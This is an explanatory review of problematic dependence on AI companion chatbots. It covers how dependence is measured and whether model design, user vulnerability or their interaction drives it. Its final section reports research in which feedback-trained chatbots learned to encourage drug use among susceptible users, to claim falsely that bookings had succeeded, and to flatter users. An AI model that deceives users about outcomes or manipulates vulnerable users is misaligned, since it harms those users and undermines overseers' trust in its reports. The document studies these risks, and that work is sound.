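# Problematic dependence on AI companions: the roles of model design and user vulnerability

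## What dependence on an AI companion is and how it is measured

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, however the product is labelled. Some companies build products for this purpose. Replika, an app that appeared in 2017, gives each user a named friend or partner, and Character.AI lets people talk to invented personalities. Together with Snapchat's My AI, such services have drawn hundreds of millions of users. But a good deal of companionship happens on general assistants such as ChatGPT, which people open for homework or email and end up confiding in. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, note that people who start with practical tasks may become emotionally engaged without realising it. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), which draws on a survey of 204 heavy chatbot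 users and 30 interviews, attributes the usual division between companions and assistants to branding and suggests that flexible language models may blur it.

Problematic dependence on an AI companion is reliance marked by distress when access is lost, failed attempts to cut down, or harm to other parts of the user's life. It is not a diagnosis. Researchers disagree about what causes it, partly because they measure it in different ways.

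These products run on large language models, which developers train in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and in doing so picks up facts, grammar and the ways people comfort and flirt with one another. Further training then refines the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that improvements in AI increasingly come from this later stage. In a standard method for chatbots, people pick the better of two replies, developers train a second model to predict those choices, and they then adjust the chatbot so that the second model scores its replies highly. Much of a chatbot's manner, including its warmth and readiness to agree, comes from this step. The company running the product then writes a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives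 before the conversation and that users normally never see. It can set a name, a personality and rules about romance. Many products also have a memory, which is software that saves details from earlier chats and feeds them back to the model as text. TechRadar's *I looked into how AI chatbots respond to emotions* lists this recall of preferences and history among the design choices that make a chatbot feel human. The same model can therefore serve as a curt coding assistant or as an affectionate partner who asks how yesterday's job interview went.

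### Attachment, dependence, problematic use and addiction

Psychologists use the word "attachment" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. In classic attachment theory, which grew out of work on infants and their caregivers, a bond must serve four functions to count as attachment, as Dolan (2026) explains in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. The person wants to stay close to the figure, turns to it in distress (a safe haven), draws on it for the confidence to explore the world (a secure base), and suffers when separated from it. Neither liking a chatbot nor using it every day meets this standard. Anthropomorphism, which is attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to a machine, is also distinct from attachment.

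Emotional dependence is feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at separation from it, and researchers measure it by questionnaire. Like attachment, it involves a safe haven and separation distress, but it need not include a secure base. Someone may be unable to do without a chatbot and still not gain the boldness elsewhere that a good attachment figure provides. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* distinguishes dependence from affection, since familiarity and fondness can explain why someone wants to return to a conversation, whereas dependence concerns how heavily they rely on the chatbot to manage distress and whether they stay in control of their use.

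Problematic use is compulsive or excessive use that continues despite bad consequences. Behavioural addiction is the strongest claim, and its criteria come from substance addiction. They include salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), tolerance (the person needs more of it for the same effect) and withdrawal. Chatbot addiction is not an official diagnosis, and Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argue in *People are not becoming “AIholic”* that the label requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment (harm to the person's work, health or relationships).

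Three invented users illustrate how much these definitions differ. Ruth talks to her companion for an hour every evening and is fond of it. She has a job she likes, a choir and a sister she phones most days, and on holiday she hardly thinks about the app. Owen uses a chatbot for about ten minutes a week, always when he is anxious. When the service went down for an afternoon, he panicked and kept reloading the page until it came back. Dana has deleted her companion app four times this year and reinstalled it each time. She loses sleep over it and no longer much enjoys the conversations.

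Ruth has companionship, and perhaps a safe haven, but nothing in her life fits problematic dependence, even though she spends far more time with her chatbot than Owen does. Owen would score high on emotional dependence but shows no problematic use. How worrying his afternoon was depends on whether it happens again and how it affects his life. An editorial, *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, proposes a test for cases like his that separates the strength of a bond from an understandable response to loss, and reserves concern for people who repeatedly struggle to adapt, with consequences for their lives. The editorial offers this as a framework to test, not as an established syndrome. Dana shows problematic use but may not be attached to her companion. Whether she has an addiction depends on how much harm the habit does, which so far includes lost sleep. Measuring dependence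 by hours of use would single out Ruth, although she is the only one of the three who is fine.

### What reviewers found in the studies

Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and their colleagues reviewed literature from 2010 to 2025 to see whether it had shown attachment or addiction in the strict sense. Their critical review, which Dolan reports, rests on 12 original studies of chatbots and robots, two of them preprints. They concluded that people form personally meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. In their account, involvement varies widely and does not follow one path from warm feelings to disorder. One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika and found that 90 percent reported loneliness and 90 percent felt moderate to high social support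 from the chatbot. Feeling supported is compatible with attachment, but it does not show that the chatbot serves all four functions of attachment.

The records of the review's first literature search did not survive, so the reviewers had to go back and check every source against published records, and the resulting set is not exhaustive. The twelve studies fail to demonstrate attachment, but they cannot rule out that some users have it. The conclusion is best read as a judgment of the evidence up to 2025 and of how loosely researchers had been using clinical terms.

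Dagnino and colleagues made a similar complaint, drawing on a larger set of studies. Their scoping review, which maps the field without grading the quality of each study, covers 37 empirical studies of problematic AI use. Seventeen came from China, and twenty sampled college or university students. The reviewers sorted the work into addiction or compulsive use, over-reliance on AI for thinking, and emotional dependence, then compared what each study was supposed to measure with the wording of its questionnaire. They found that five of the eight studies of emotional dependence measured it with addiction scales. One of those five, the largest study in the review with 3,843 adolescents, used an adapted smartphone addiction scale. One of the other three, a study of Replika users, took seven of its items from a questionnaire on fast-food addiction.

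Other scales borrow from different sources. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale follows the criteria for internet gaming disorder in the American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5-TR. Another questionnaire, which five further studies in the review adopted, defines dependence on AI partly through the need to keep up an image and the fear of becoming obsolete. Those sound more like career worries than ties to a chatbot. *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, a 2026 paper, combined several of these instruments in one survey of young adults, along with a scale of affective dependence from research on human relationships. It had to remove overlapping items because questionnaires with "problematic use", "dependence" and "addiction" in their titles contained some of the same questions.

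### How fondness becomes a symptom

The problem is clearest in the items of the LLM-D12, a questionnaire on dependency on large language models. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) prints them in English and Spanish. Under "relationship dependency", respondents rate statements such as "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion" and "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone". Another is that the chatbot makes their social life more engaging. Ruth would agree with all three, but none of them concerns distress, loss of control or harm, and the last describes a benefit.

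Standard statistical checks do not catch this. The item about feeling less alone has a scalability coefficient of 0.64. This coefficient measures how well an item fits with the rest of its scale, and values above 0.5 are conventionally considered strong. But a good fit shows only that people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others, not that what they have in common is a problem.

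Liam Satchell and colleagues made the same point by satire in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*. They replaced the references to social media in well-known social media addiction scales with "spending time with friends". For example, according to the British Psychological Society, an item about spending more time on Facebook than intended became having "spent more time with friends than I initially intended". The new questionnaire passed most of the field's customary validation checks. Scores were stable over four weeks and correlated plausibly with personality and risk-taking. Under the more lenient of two scoring rules from the social media literature, 69% of the 807 participants counted as addicted to their friends.

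That rule counts "neither agree nor disagree" as a sign of addiction, and classes a person as addicted if they give that answer or a stronger one on just over half of the 37 items. Twenty of the items are about thinking of friends and wanting to see them ("I often think about the times I've spent with friends"), so a respondent could be classed as addicted on those alone. The average scores suggest that most of the people classed as addicted liked their friends and were coping well enough. On the five-point scale, Satchell and colleagues recorded a mean of 3.34 for the items about friends and only 2.37 for those about disruption to work, sleep and family.

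The joke has limits, because friends are not designed to hold a user's attention, and some people who score high on a badly built scale may still be unwell. But it does give reason to distrust headline rates. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites a study whose questionnaire placed 76% of 1,000 chatbot users in the range of light to moderate dependence. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of them had a life like Ruth's. The reviewers also observe that some home-made scales do not separate emotional from practical dependence, while others measure strong attachment but include no indicator of dependence.

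Newer scales measure different aspects of attachment separately, but a single total score can still mislead. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) introduces a scale with separate parts for emotional realism, separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. Total scores correlated almost equally with anxious attachment to the AI (.54, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and with flourishing that respondents linked to AI (.53), so a high scorer may be anxious, thriving or both. The 15-item AI Attachment Scale, tested on 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States, separates emotional closeness from using AI in place of human contact. One of its developers, Andree Hartanto, told Research@SMU (2026) that without valid measures, researchers cannot easily know whether they are studying attachment, dependency, liking, trust or general technology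 use.

Addiction scales can also miss a growing preference for AI over human company. Dagnino and colleagues point out that criteria such as tolerance and withdrawal are poorly suited to detecting it, and that gambling machines do not adapt to a player's mood or simulate understanding. Someone could drift away from friends over a year without ever craving the app. Even if the addiction label is doubtful, users' accounts of their problems should be taken seriously. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries in which users described their own chatbot use as addictive. These posts cannot establish a disorder or show how common the problem is, but they do show that some real users report problems like Dana's.

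### Why the choice of measure affects the search for causes

Dagnino and colleagues regrouped the studies in their review by what the questionnaires actually measured, and found that the correlates of dependence differed by measure. In studies with addiction-style items, the correlates were mostly characteristics of the user: depression, loneliness, social anxiety, low self-esteem, being young and being male. In the few studies with items on emotional ties, the correlates included loneliness and anxious attachment, but also the user's view of the chatbot as warm, sentient, trustworthy or emotionally intelligent. The choice of measure therefore affects whether dependence appears to come mainly from the user or also from the product. Part of this difference reflects what researchers chose to ask, since according to the review, it was the studies of emotional ties that examined how the system's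 own characteristics might foster dependence. Perceived warmth also can't show whether the user or the software is responsible, because it depends on both.

Items on a dependence scale can also overlap with measures of the things dependence is compared with. If agreeing that a chatbot is like a genuine companion adds to a person's dependence score, people who anthropomorphise chatbots will look more dependent whatever the state of their lives, and a correlation between the two is partly built into the questionnaire. Dagnino and colleagues found a clear case in a study that treated anxiety about AI as a separate variable related to dependence, although its items for the two were similar. Overlap can also distort the results of experiments. If a company made its chatbot colder, scores might well fall on items about companionship and feeling less alone, even though Ruth had lost something she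 enjoyed and Dana was still reinstalling the app.

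## Three explanations and what "interaction" means

Dana keeps reinstalling an app that she no longer much enjoys. According to the design explanation, she does this mainly because of how developers trained the model and how the company built the product. According to the vulnerability explanation, she does it mainly because of traits and circumstances she already had when she first opened the app. According to the interaction explanation, the app and her circumstances together caused her dependence, and neither would have done so alone. Most of the theory comes from similar, earlier debates among researchers about gambling machines and the internet.

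### The design explanation

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed version of the design explanation for chatbots in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*. They trace paths from causes, such as commercial incentives, to traits of the companion, and from those traits to harms. One trait is the lack of a natural ending. Human friends move away, drift apart or die, but a companion can stay available indefinitely, and some Replika users feel guilty about "abandoning" theirs. Another is high attachment anxiety, where the software behaves like a partner who fears being left. Knox and colleagues count users as harmed if they are worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison matters most for the design explanation, because a lonely man may be better off with a clingy companion than with none and may still be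 harmed by its clinginess.

Knox and colleagues present these paths as hypotheses. They looked for traits in news reports, expert discussions and science fiction, and did not test whether the traits cause the harms. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) did describe such behaviour, however, including companions that claimed to need them or said that family and friends would not understand them. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. Another participant suspected that the platform sent unprompted messages partly to encourage people to chat, but still came to feel that the companion's sense of time depended almost entirely on their conversations.

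The design explanation doesn't require anyone to have intended the result. In *Emotional Reliance on AI*, Cheong, Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 workshop where they asked thirteen researchers to map the triggers of emotional reliance. The group classed instant replies and emotional consistency as deliberate choices, but saw training on human feedback mostly as an indirect contributor. Some policymakers already favour the design explanation. A Virginia state commission's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* attributes the risks and harms of chatbots to the underlying technology and its design features. However, it describes the documented emotional harms only as correlated with chatbots.

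The explanation owes a lot to the anthropologist Natasha Schüll, who did research in Las Vegas between 1992 and 2007 for her book *Addiction by Design* (2012). Mollie, a gambler she interviewed, spent entire paychecks on video poker over two-day binges and cashed in her life insurance to keep playing. She told Schüll that she played to stay in "that machine zone where nothing else matters", not to win. Schüll shows how the machines' design helps players stay in this zone. A player can finish a game every three to four seconds, without waiting for a dealer or a horse race. Newer machines pay out frequent small wins instead of rare jackpots. MIT News' *Understanding gambling addiction* describes one gambler who felt irritated when she won, because she had to wait while the credits went up.

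Schüll's best evidence for the importance of the product is a comparison between forms of gambling. Regular players of video gambling devices became addicted in about one year, compared with three and a half years for other gamblers, even when they had previously gambled regularly in other ways without trouble. People who take up machines may differ from people who bet on horses, so the difference may not be due to the machines alone. But a history of harmless gambling makes it unlikely that these people were bound to become addicts whatever they played. Schüll also interviewed two players who described their play in nearly the same terms, though one was a young waitress who lived in a trailer park and played nickel machines, and the other was an older businessman from a gated community who played dollar machines.

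Schüll places addiction in the "dynamic interaction" between gambler and machine, though people often cite her as if she blamed the machines alone. She denies that the two sides bear equal responsibility. Gamblers use the machine to act on themselves, whereas designers and managers act on other people from a distance. She told MIT News that people in the industry talk about how to raise profits, not how to addict people, and she thinks the damage can follow from that pursuit of profit.

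The strongest form of the design explanation is that many ordinary users of companion apps, though not all, will become dependent, and that far fewer of the same people would if they used a different product.

### The vulnerability explanation

As a psychology student with a strong interest in gaming, Daniel Kardefelt-Winther found that little of what he read about "internet addiction" matched his own experience. *A conceptual and methodological critique of internet addiction research* (2013) sets out his alternative, compensatory internet use, in which people go online to escape real problems or relieve a low mood, sometimes with bad results. His doctoral thesis, *Excessive internet use*, treats heavy use as coping. Someone with an unhappy life finds an activity that helps, gives it more and more time, and neglects other things. The neglect does real damage, but on this account the heavy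 use is a sign of the underlying problem, not an addiction in its own right.

One attraction of this view is that it allows for heavy use that does a person good, which addiction scales tend to miss, as Ruth's case showed. Another is that it draws attention to people's reasons for using a companion. If Dana started using hers after a divorce, it may be useful to ask what the app does for her that nothing else does. Unless her situation changes, deleting the app may only send her to another one, or to online games. Kardefelt-Winther began his research wanting to challenge the idea that some people get into serious trouble, but changed his mind after meeting enough of them.

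The medium still matters in his account, because people can only meet a need through something the medium offers. But he has little reason to ask whether a company designed the medium to create or deepen the need. For chatbots, the needs and traits researchers most often propose are loneliness and attachment anxiety.

The gambling industry has a cruder version. Schüll quotes a 2010 paper from the American Gaming Association: "the problem is not in the products [players] abuse, but within the individuals". The industry has an interest in this conclusion, but it could still be true. A common argument for it is that only a small minority of people get into trouble, which suggests something unusual about them. About 1 to 2 percent of the general population meet the criteria for pathological gambling, and another 3 to 4 percent have milder problems. Schüll replies that many find it misleading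 to measure the problem in the general population, because the share is much higher among people who gamble. Among regular gamblers it is 20 percent by some estimates, and problem gamblers supply 30 to 60 percent of gambling revenue.

The same caution applies to chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI finding that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That figure is a share of all active users, including those who only wanted a recipe or help with a spreadsheet, so the share among people who use ChatGPT for company could be much higher. A low rate is also weak evidence about causes, because a product can be responsible for a rare harm.

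### The interaction explanation

The best-known theory of this kind is the I-PACE model, which Matthias Brand and colleagues introduced in 2016 for disorders of internet use. Brand, Wegmann and colleagues (2019) extended it to gambling, compulsive shopping and other behaviours in *The Interaction of Person-Affect-Cognition-Execution (I-PACE) model for addictive behaviors*. They propose that an addictive behaviour develops "only in interactions" between a person's predispositions and what particular situations offer.

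Owen, who turns to a chatbot when he is anxious, illustrates the steps. In the model, his predispositions might include social anxiety, impulsivity or bad experiences in early childhood (the person component). A mood or an outside cue, such as a notification, triggers feelings and thoughts, including an urge to open the app (affect and cognition). Whether he acts on the urge depends partly on his general self-control (execution). If opening the app makes him feel better, he learns to expect relief and may start to treat the chatbot as his way of handling anxiety in general. The next bad mood then brings a stronger urge.

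Brand and colleagues separate this early stage from a later one, in which the behaviour becomes a habit. Urges turn into craving, relief from feeling bad comes to matter more than pleasure, and the person finds it harder to resist these cues even if their self-control is otherwise intact. Owen is nowhere near that stage at ten minutes a week. Dana might have reached it, which would explain why she reinstalls an app she doesn't enjoy.

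Despite its name, the model covers people in much more detail than products. Brand and colleagues state that the 2019 version concentrates on the individual, and leave features of the medium to later, more specific versions. *The Comparative Trap* (2026) lists several studies that have since extended I-PACE to generative AI, and describes the support for that extension as preliminary. In one application, *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025), the person component consists entirely of user characteristics, namely self-esteem, attention deficit, trust in outsiders and how people see themselves in relation to others. A study that measures nothing about what the chatbot does can test little more than the vulnerability explanation, whatever theory it cites.

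Some research on companions treats design and users more evenly. Shen and colleagues sorted Reddit users' accounts of chatbot addiction into types and listed the design factors and user circumstances separately for each. For people attached to a chatbot as if to a real person, the design factors were agreeableness and emotional manipulation by a human-seeming character, and the circumstance was loneliness. For people absorbed in role-play, the design factors were customisation and the option of running several chats, and the circumstance was a tendency to daydream to a harmful degree. If these pairings are right, the vulnerable users and the dangerous features differ between types of addiction, and a study could easily test the wrong pair and find nothing.

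*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) examines teenagers' over-reliance on AI companions through the idea of an affordance, a possibility for action that depends on both the environment and the person acting. It also describes how subscriptions, memory limits and changes to the model can turn emotional attachment into technical and economic dependence. On this account, a teenager may begin by wanting someone to talk to and end up tied to one company because the companion and their shared history exist only on its service.

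### Three meanings of the word

"Interaction" has at least three meanings in these arguments, and writers often switch between them. It can mean that both factors are necessary. It can mean moderation, where the size of one factor's effect depends on the level of the other. Or it can mean a feedback loop, where the user's behaviour changes the model's replies, which then change the user's behaviour.

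Dependence on a chatbot trivially requires both a user and a product. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) shows how uninformative such statements are. It defines a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces a disease, and calls each condition in the set a component cause. Flipping a switch, which people tend to think of as the cause of a light turning on, is one component among several, because the bulb, the wiring and the power supply must also work. By this reasoning, every disease has both genetic and environmental causes. Even death by lightning has a genetic component, because partly heritable psychiatric conditions can influence whether someone takes shelter in a storm.

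The claim becomes substantive, and could turn out to be false, once it names particular factors. For example, some people might become dependent only if they have nobody to confide in and their companion also says that it misses them. The two factors need not act at the same time. Rothman and Greenland give the example of a head injury that damages someone's balance and contributes, years later, to a broken hip on an icy path. Similarly, a lonely adolescence could combine with an app update twenty years later to cause dependence.

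Moderation and feedback loops are substantive too, but they are different claims and call for different evidence.

### Moderation in numbers

Take the companion that says it misses the user as the design feature, and having nobody to confide in as the vulnerability. Suppose these are the risks of becoming dependent within a year, and that the differences between them are entirely causal:

| | Someone to confide in | Nobody to confide in |
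|---|---|---|
| Companion without the feature | 1% | 4% |
| Companion with the feature | 3% | 12% |

The figures are invented. They are copied from Rothman and Greenland's hypothetical table of head and neck cancer rates among people who drink, smoke, do both or do neither, but are given here as percentages instead of cases per 100,000 person-years.

The feature alone raises the background risk from 1% to 3%, and the vulnerability alone raises it to 4%. If these increases simply added up, people with both would have a risk of 6%. Their actual risk is 12%, well above that. But the feature also triples the risk and the vulnerability quadruples it, so if the effects multiply, the expected risk is exactly 12% and there is no excess.

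Two researchers with the same data could therefore publish opposite findings about moderation without either making a mistake. A researcher who uses standard software can also choose a scale without noticing. Logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no outcomes, combines effects by multiplying odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). On that scale, the separate effects predict a risk of about 11.3%. This is so close to 12% that only a very large study could detect the difference, so most researchers would report no significant interaction.

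*On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) reviews a long dispute in epidemiology about which scale to use. It recounts an argument for using the additive scale in public health and individual decisions, provided that the number of cases is what matters. The table shows why. Removing the feature cuts the risk by two thirds in both groups, so they look alike on the multiplicative scale. But it prevents 80 cases among 1,000 people with nobody to confide in, and only 20 among 1,000 people who have someone. A company that could change the product for only one group would therefore prevent more cases by choosing the people with nobody to confide in.

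If neither factor ever protects anyone, an excess over addition also means that some people become dependent only because they have both factors. Of every 1,000 people with both, 120 become dependent, and for at least 60 of them, either a different companion or a friend would have prevented it.

A study that finds no excess, however, has not shown that the factors work separately. Pearce and Greenland imagine a group of two people. In a chatbot version of their example, one person becomes dependent if exposed to either factor, and the other only if exposed to both. Each factor alone then produces one case and both together produce two, so the effects add up exactly even though one person needed the combination. The totals would be the same if one person reacted only to the feature and the other only to the vulnerability.

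### Why blame cannot be divided into shares

Among 1,000 users with both factors, removing the feature lowers the number of dependent users from 120 to 40, preventing two thirds of cases. Giving everyone a confidant lowers it from 120 to 30, preventing three quarters. These shares add up to more than 100% (about 142%) because they both include the people who needed both factors to become dependent. Removing either factor would have prevented their dependence.

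The shares of dependence attributable to different causes can add up to any total, even above 100%, because a single case can have more than one cause. If a study found that loneliness accounts for 75% of dependence, a company would be wrong to conclude that its product's design accounts for at most 25%. Rothman and Greenland describe the same mistake in a 1970s dispute over a claim that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to people's jobs. Critics assumed that each case had only one cause, so they added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% remained.

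The geneticist Richard Lewontin made a related point in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006). If two men each lay bricks for a wall, counting the bricks shows who did more. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick does not show who contributed more. Scientists often try to avoid this problem by asking instead how much of the variation between individuals is associated with variation in each factor. Lewontin objected that the answer holds only for the population sampled.

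Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with yellow shanks, a trait that appears in certain strains of fowl when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic, since only one strain gets it. A farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white will think the diet causes it, and both farmers will be right about their own farms.

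A survey of people who all use the same companion app resembles the farm where every bird eats yellow corn. In the invented example, if everyone's companion had the feature, the survey would find a risk of 12% among people with nobody to confide in and 3% among the rest. That difference would come entirely from the users, yet removing the feature would still prevent two thirds of the cases. An experiment that gives different versions of a chatbot to very similar students resembles the other farm, and its results will tend to point to design as the explanation.

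Lewontin also shows that holding one factor constant can increase variation. Suppose half of each group has a companion with the feature. The average gap in risk between people with and without a confidant is then six percentage points. If the company gives the feature to everybody, the product no longer varies, and the gap widens to nine percentage points. Differences between users would look more important when the product became more harmful.

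How common each factor is also matters. Imagine 1,000 people whose companions all have the feature, of whom 100 are vulnerable because they have nobody to confide in. Twelve of those 100 become dependent, and so do 27 of the other 900. The vulnerable users run four times the risk but make up less than a third of the dependent users, so a company that protected only people it had identified as vulnerable would miss most of those who become dependent.

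Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's own examples blur the line between observed effects and measurable factors, and so hide how hard it is to get from one to the other. The same objection applies to chatbots. If one app has more dependent users than another, that difference does not show whether its memory, flattery or late-night messages are responsible. Researchers would still have to vary each feature separately.

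This arithmetic doesn't determine who ought to act. A company can change a feature for all its users in one update, but nobody can supply every lonely user with a confidant. Schüll argues that the people who configure the machines bear a particular responsibility, and that argument doesn't depend on their causing a larger share of the cases.

### Feedback loops

The table of four risks leaves out time. *R. A. Fisher, Lancelot Hogben, and the origin(s) of genotype-environment interaction* (2008) traces a similar gap in biology, where there were two concepts of interaction from the start. Fisher's was statistical and came out of his attempts to divide the variation in a population between nature and nurture, while the other was developmental. A feedback loop is closer to the developmental concept because both concern how something comes about.

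Moderation and feedback can each occur without the other. A slot machine with fixed odds works the same way for everyone but may still be more dangerous to some players than to others, which is moderation without feedback. There would be feedback without moderation if every companion flattered its user a little more each week, every user responded by talking for longer, and dependence rose equally in people with and without a confidant.

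Brand and colleagues already describe a loop, but it involves changes in the user. Relief changes what Owen expects from the app, while the app can stay the same. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) describes a similar cycle in AI companionship, in which the satisfactions people get from a companion reshape their needs and guide their later use. Its model also usefully allows for people to disengage, since a loop doesn't have to lead to ever heavier use. Owen might find that the chatbot's reassurance comforts him less over time, and use it less.

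For both sides to change, the product must respond to the user. In gambling, this response came largely from the industry, which, as Schüll describes, tracked individual players and adjusted its machines to keep them playing longer. A language model can do some of this within a single conversation, because each reply depends on what the user has already written. Software with a memory carries the effect into later conversations. For example, Owen writes that he is panicking, and the chatbot comforts him. He then describes his fears in more detail, and the replies focus on them more and more. Psychiatrists have made a claim of this kind in describing a "technological folie à deux", in which a user and a chatbot strengthen each other's beliefs.

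If such loops exist, they also make vulnerability harder to measure. Someone may become lonelier over six months of using a companion, then take a survey that treats their loneliness as having existed before they started. To tell whether the loneliness came first or developed during use, researchers need to measure it before the person starts using the companion, then repeatedly measure both the user and the chatbot's replies.

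### What each explanation predicts

A correlation between loneliness and dependence fits all three explanations. Lonely people might become dependent on almost anything, they might spend more hours with a product that would make anyone dependent, or they might be the people whom a particular feature makes dependent. Other kinds of evidence distinguish the explanations more clearly. In the table, "interaction" means moderation measured in numbers of cases, except in entries that mention feedback.

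| Kind of study | Design explanation | Vulnerability explanation | Interaction explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of models without human users | Training and product choices change how strongly a model seeks a bond or flatters | Models may differ, but this matters little for dependence | For feedback, models must reply differently as a simulated user becomes more distressed or attached |
| Experiments that change the model's behaviour | One version produces more dependence in most kinds of user | Versions make little difference | Versions make a larger difference among vulnerable users |
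| Trials that assign people to use a chatbot or not | Dependence rises even among people who had not sought a companion | Little effect, except where people already had unmet needs | A small average effect can hide a large one in some users |
| Surveys and long-term studies | Products differ in dependence even when their users started out alike | Earlier traits predict later dependence on any product | Traits predict dependence more strongly for some products; for feedback, use and distress each predict later changes in the other |
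| Conversation records and users' accounts | The model often makes the first move towards closeness, with all kinds of user | Users arrive with the need and ask for closeness from the start | For feedback, each side's messages escalate in response to the other's |
| Changes to products | Dependence falls when a company removes the feature | People move to another app or habit | Dependence falls most among vulnerable users |

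## How training and business aims shape what companions do

If the design explanation is right, developers' choices must affect how strongly a chatbot flatters people or encourages them to bond with it. A company can encourage this bond deliberately, for example by giving a character lines about needing the user. It can also make a chatbot clingy unintentionally, by training the model on the replies people liked best.

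### Training on approval

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to write replies that score highly on a combination of reward signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these signals measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The model's behavior depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how much weight it gives each one.

Suppose Owen writes late at night that he is panicking about work. The chatbot could suggest a breathing exercise and ask whether he has talked to his brother. Or it could say that his fears make complete sense, that it will always be there for him, and that he should tell it everything. He gives the second reply a thumbs up because it makes him feel better. Training on that rating makes warmth, agreement and invitations to keep talking all slightly more likely, because the rating doesn't show which of them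 he liked. He also gives the rating within seconds, so the training doesn't account for whether he leans on the chatbot more heavily a month later. Training can therefore make him dependent even if neither the company nor the model plans it.

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean excessive agreement, flattery or validation. Relationship-seeking is behaviour that invites a bond, such as claiming to have feelings or a personal stake in the user's life. The reply Owen liked contains some of both. People don't always reward such replies, since some find flattery irritating. A strong enough reward for accuracy can also limit flattery.

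In practice, it is hard for a company to make a chatbot warm without also making it flatter users. Knox and colleagues treat constant friendliness as a separate trait from sycophancy, because a friendly chatbot can still correct its user. But in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found that warmth made chatbots less accurate, especially when users were wrong. They rewrote the chatbot's side of 3,667 message pairs from real conversations in a warmer style, kept the content the same, and trained five models on the result. On questions about general knowledge, medicine and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rates were about 7 percentage points higher on average than the original models'. When the user's message also contained a false belief, the gap was 11 points.

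The gap also grew to 11.9 points when users sounded sad, compared with 6.8 for questions with nothing personal in them. Ibrahim and colleagues retrained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style and saw little or no loss of accuracy, so retraining in itself did not cause the errors. Telling those two models to be warm in a system prompt had an effect similar to warm retraining, but weaker and less consistent. Nobody had rewarded any of these models for agreeing with people. However, the tests used questions with right answers, and much of what people tell a companion has no right answer to check against, as when Dana writes that her sister has never cared about her.

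### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Companies have good reasons to train models on ratings from their own users. The ratings are free, reflect satisfaction and therefore revenue, and help a model adapt to individual tastes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the possible effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. A second language model simulated the users and rated the chatbot's replies.

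The researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single replies rather than comparisons between two. They trained the model on its best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the retrained model, and repeated the cycle. In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by things like drugs or violence, and gave it high ratings if it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Within a few rounds, the therapy chatbot was encouraging drug use and the booking chatbot was falsely telling users that the booking had gone through.

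This is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers had set up every user to reward bad behaviour. The more important experiment mixed two kinds of therapy users. The background text implied that a small group were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The rest came across as independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when the susceptible group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating everyone else appropriately. This happened even when the background text didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible, so other differences between the groups were enough for the model to tell them apart. The therapy conversations were also only one exchange long, and the model therefore didn't need to learn any long-term strategy.

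The usual safeguards did not work well. Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, with little effect. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. That often helped, but the booking chatbot then switched from lying to talking people out of their trips. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity would not have revealed the problem to a developer, because the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on them as it had before training.

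These results complicate the argument about whether design or vulnerability causes dependence, because both explanations tend to assume that every user of an app gets roughly the same chatbot. Ruth and Owen could use the same app and get different treatment, because training has tied the model's behaviour to signs of vulnerability. The users most susceptible to a behaviour may therefore be the ones who receive it.

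If the companion in the invented table of risks says that it misses its user only when that user has nobody to confide in, those users have a 12% risk of becoming dependent and everyone else has a 1% risk. Researchers who surveyed the app's users would find this twelvefold difference and might attribute nearly all of it to loneliness. Yet if the company removed the feature, the lonely users' risk would fall to 4%. Evidence that seems to strongly support the vulnerability explanation would therefore partly reflect how the company had trained its model.

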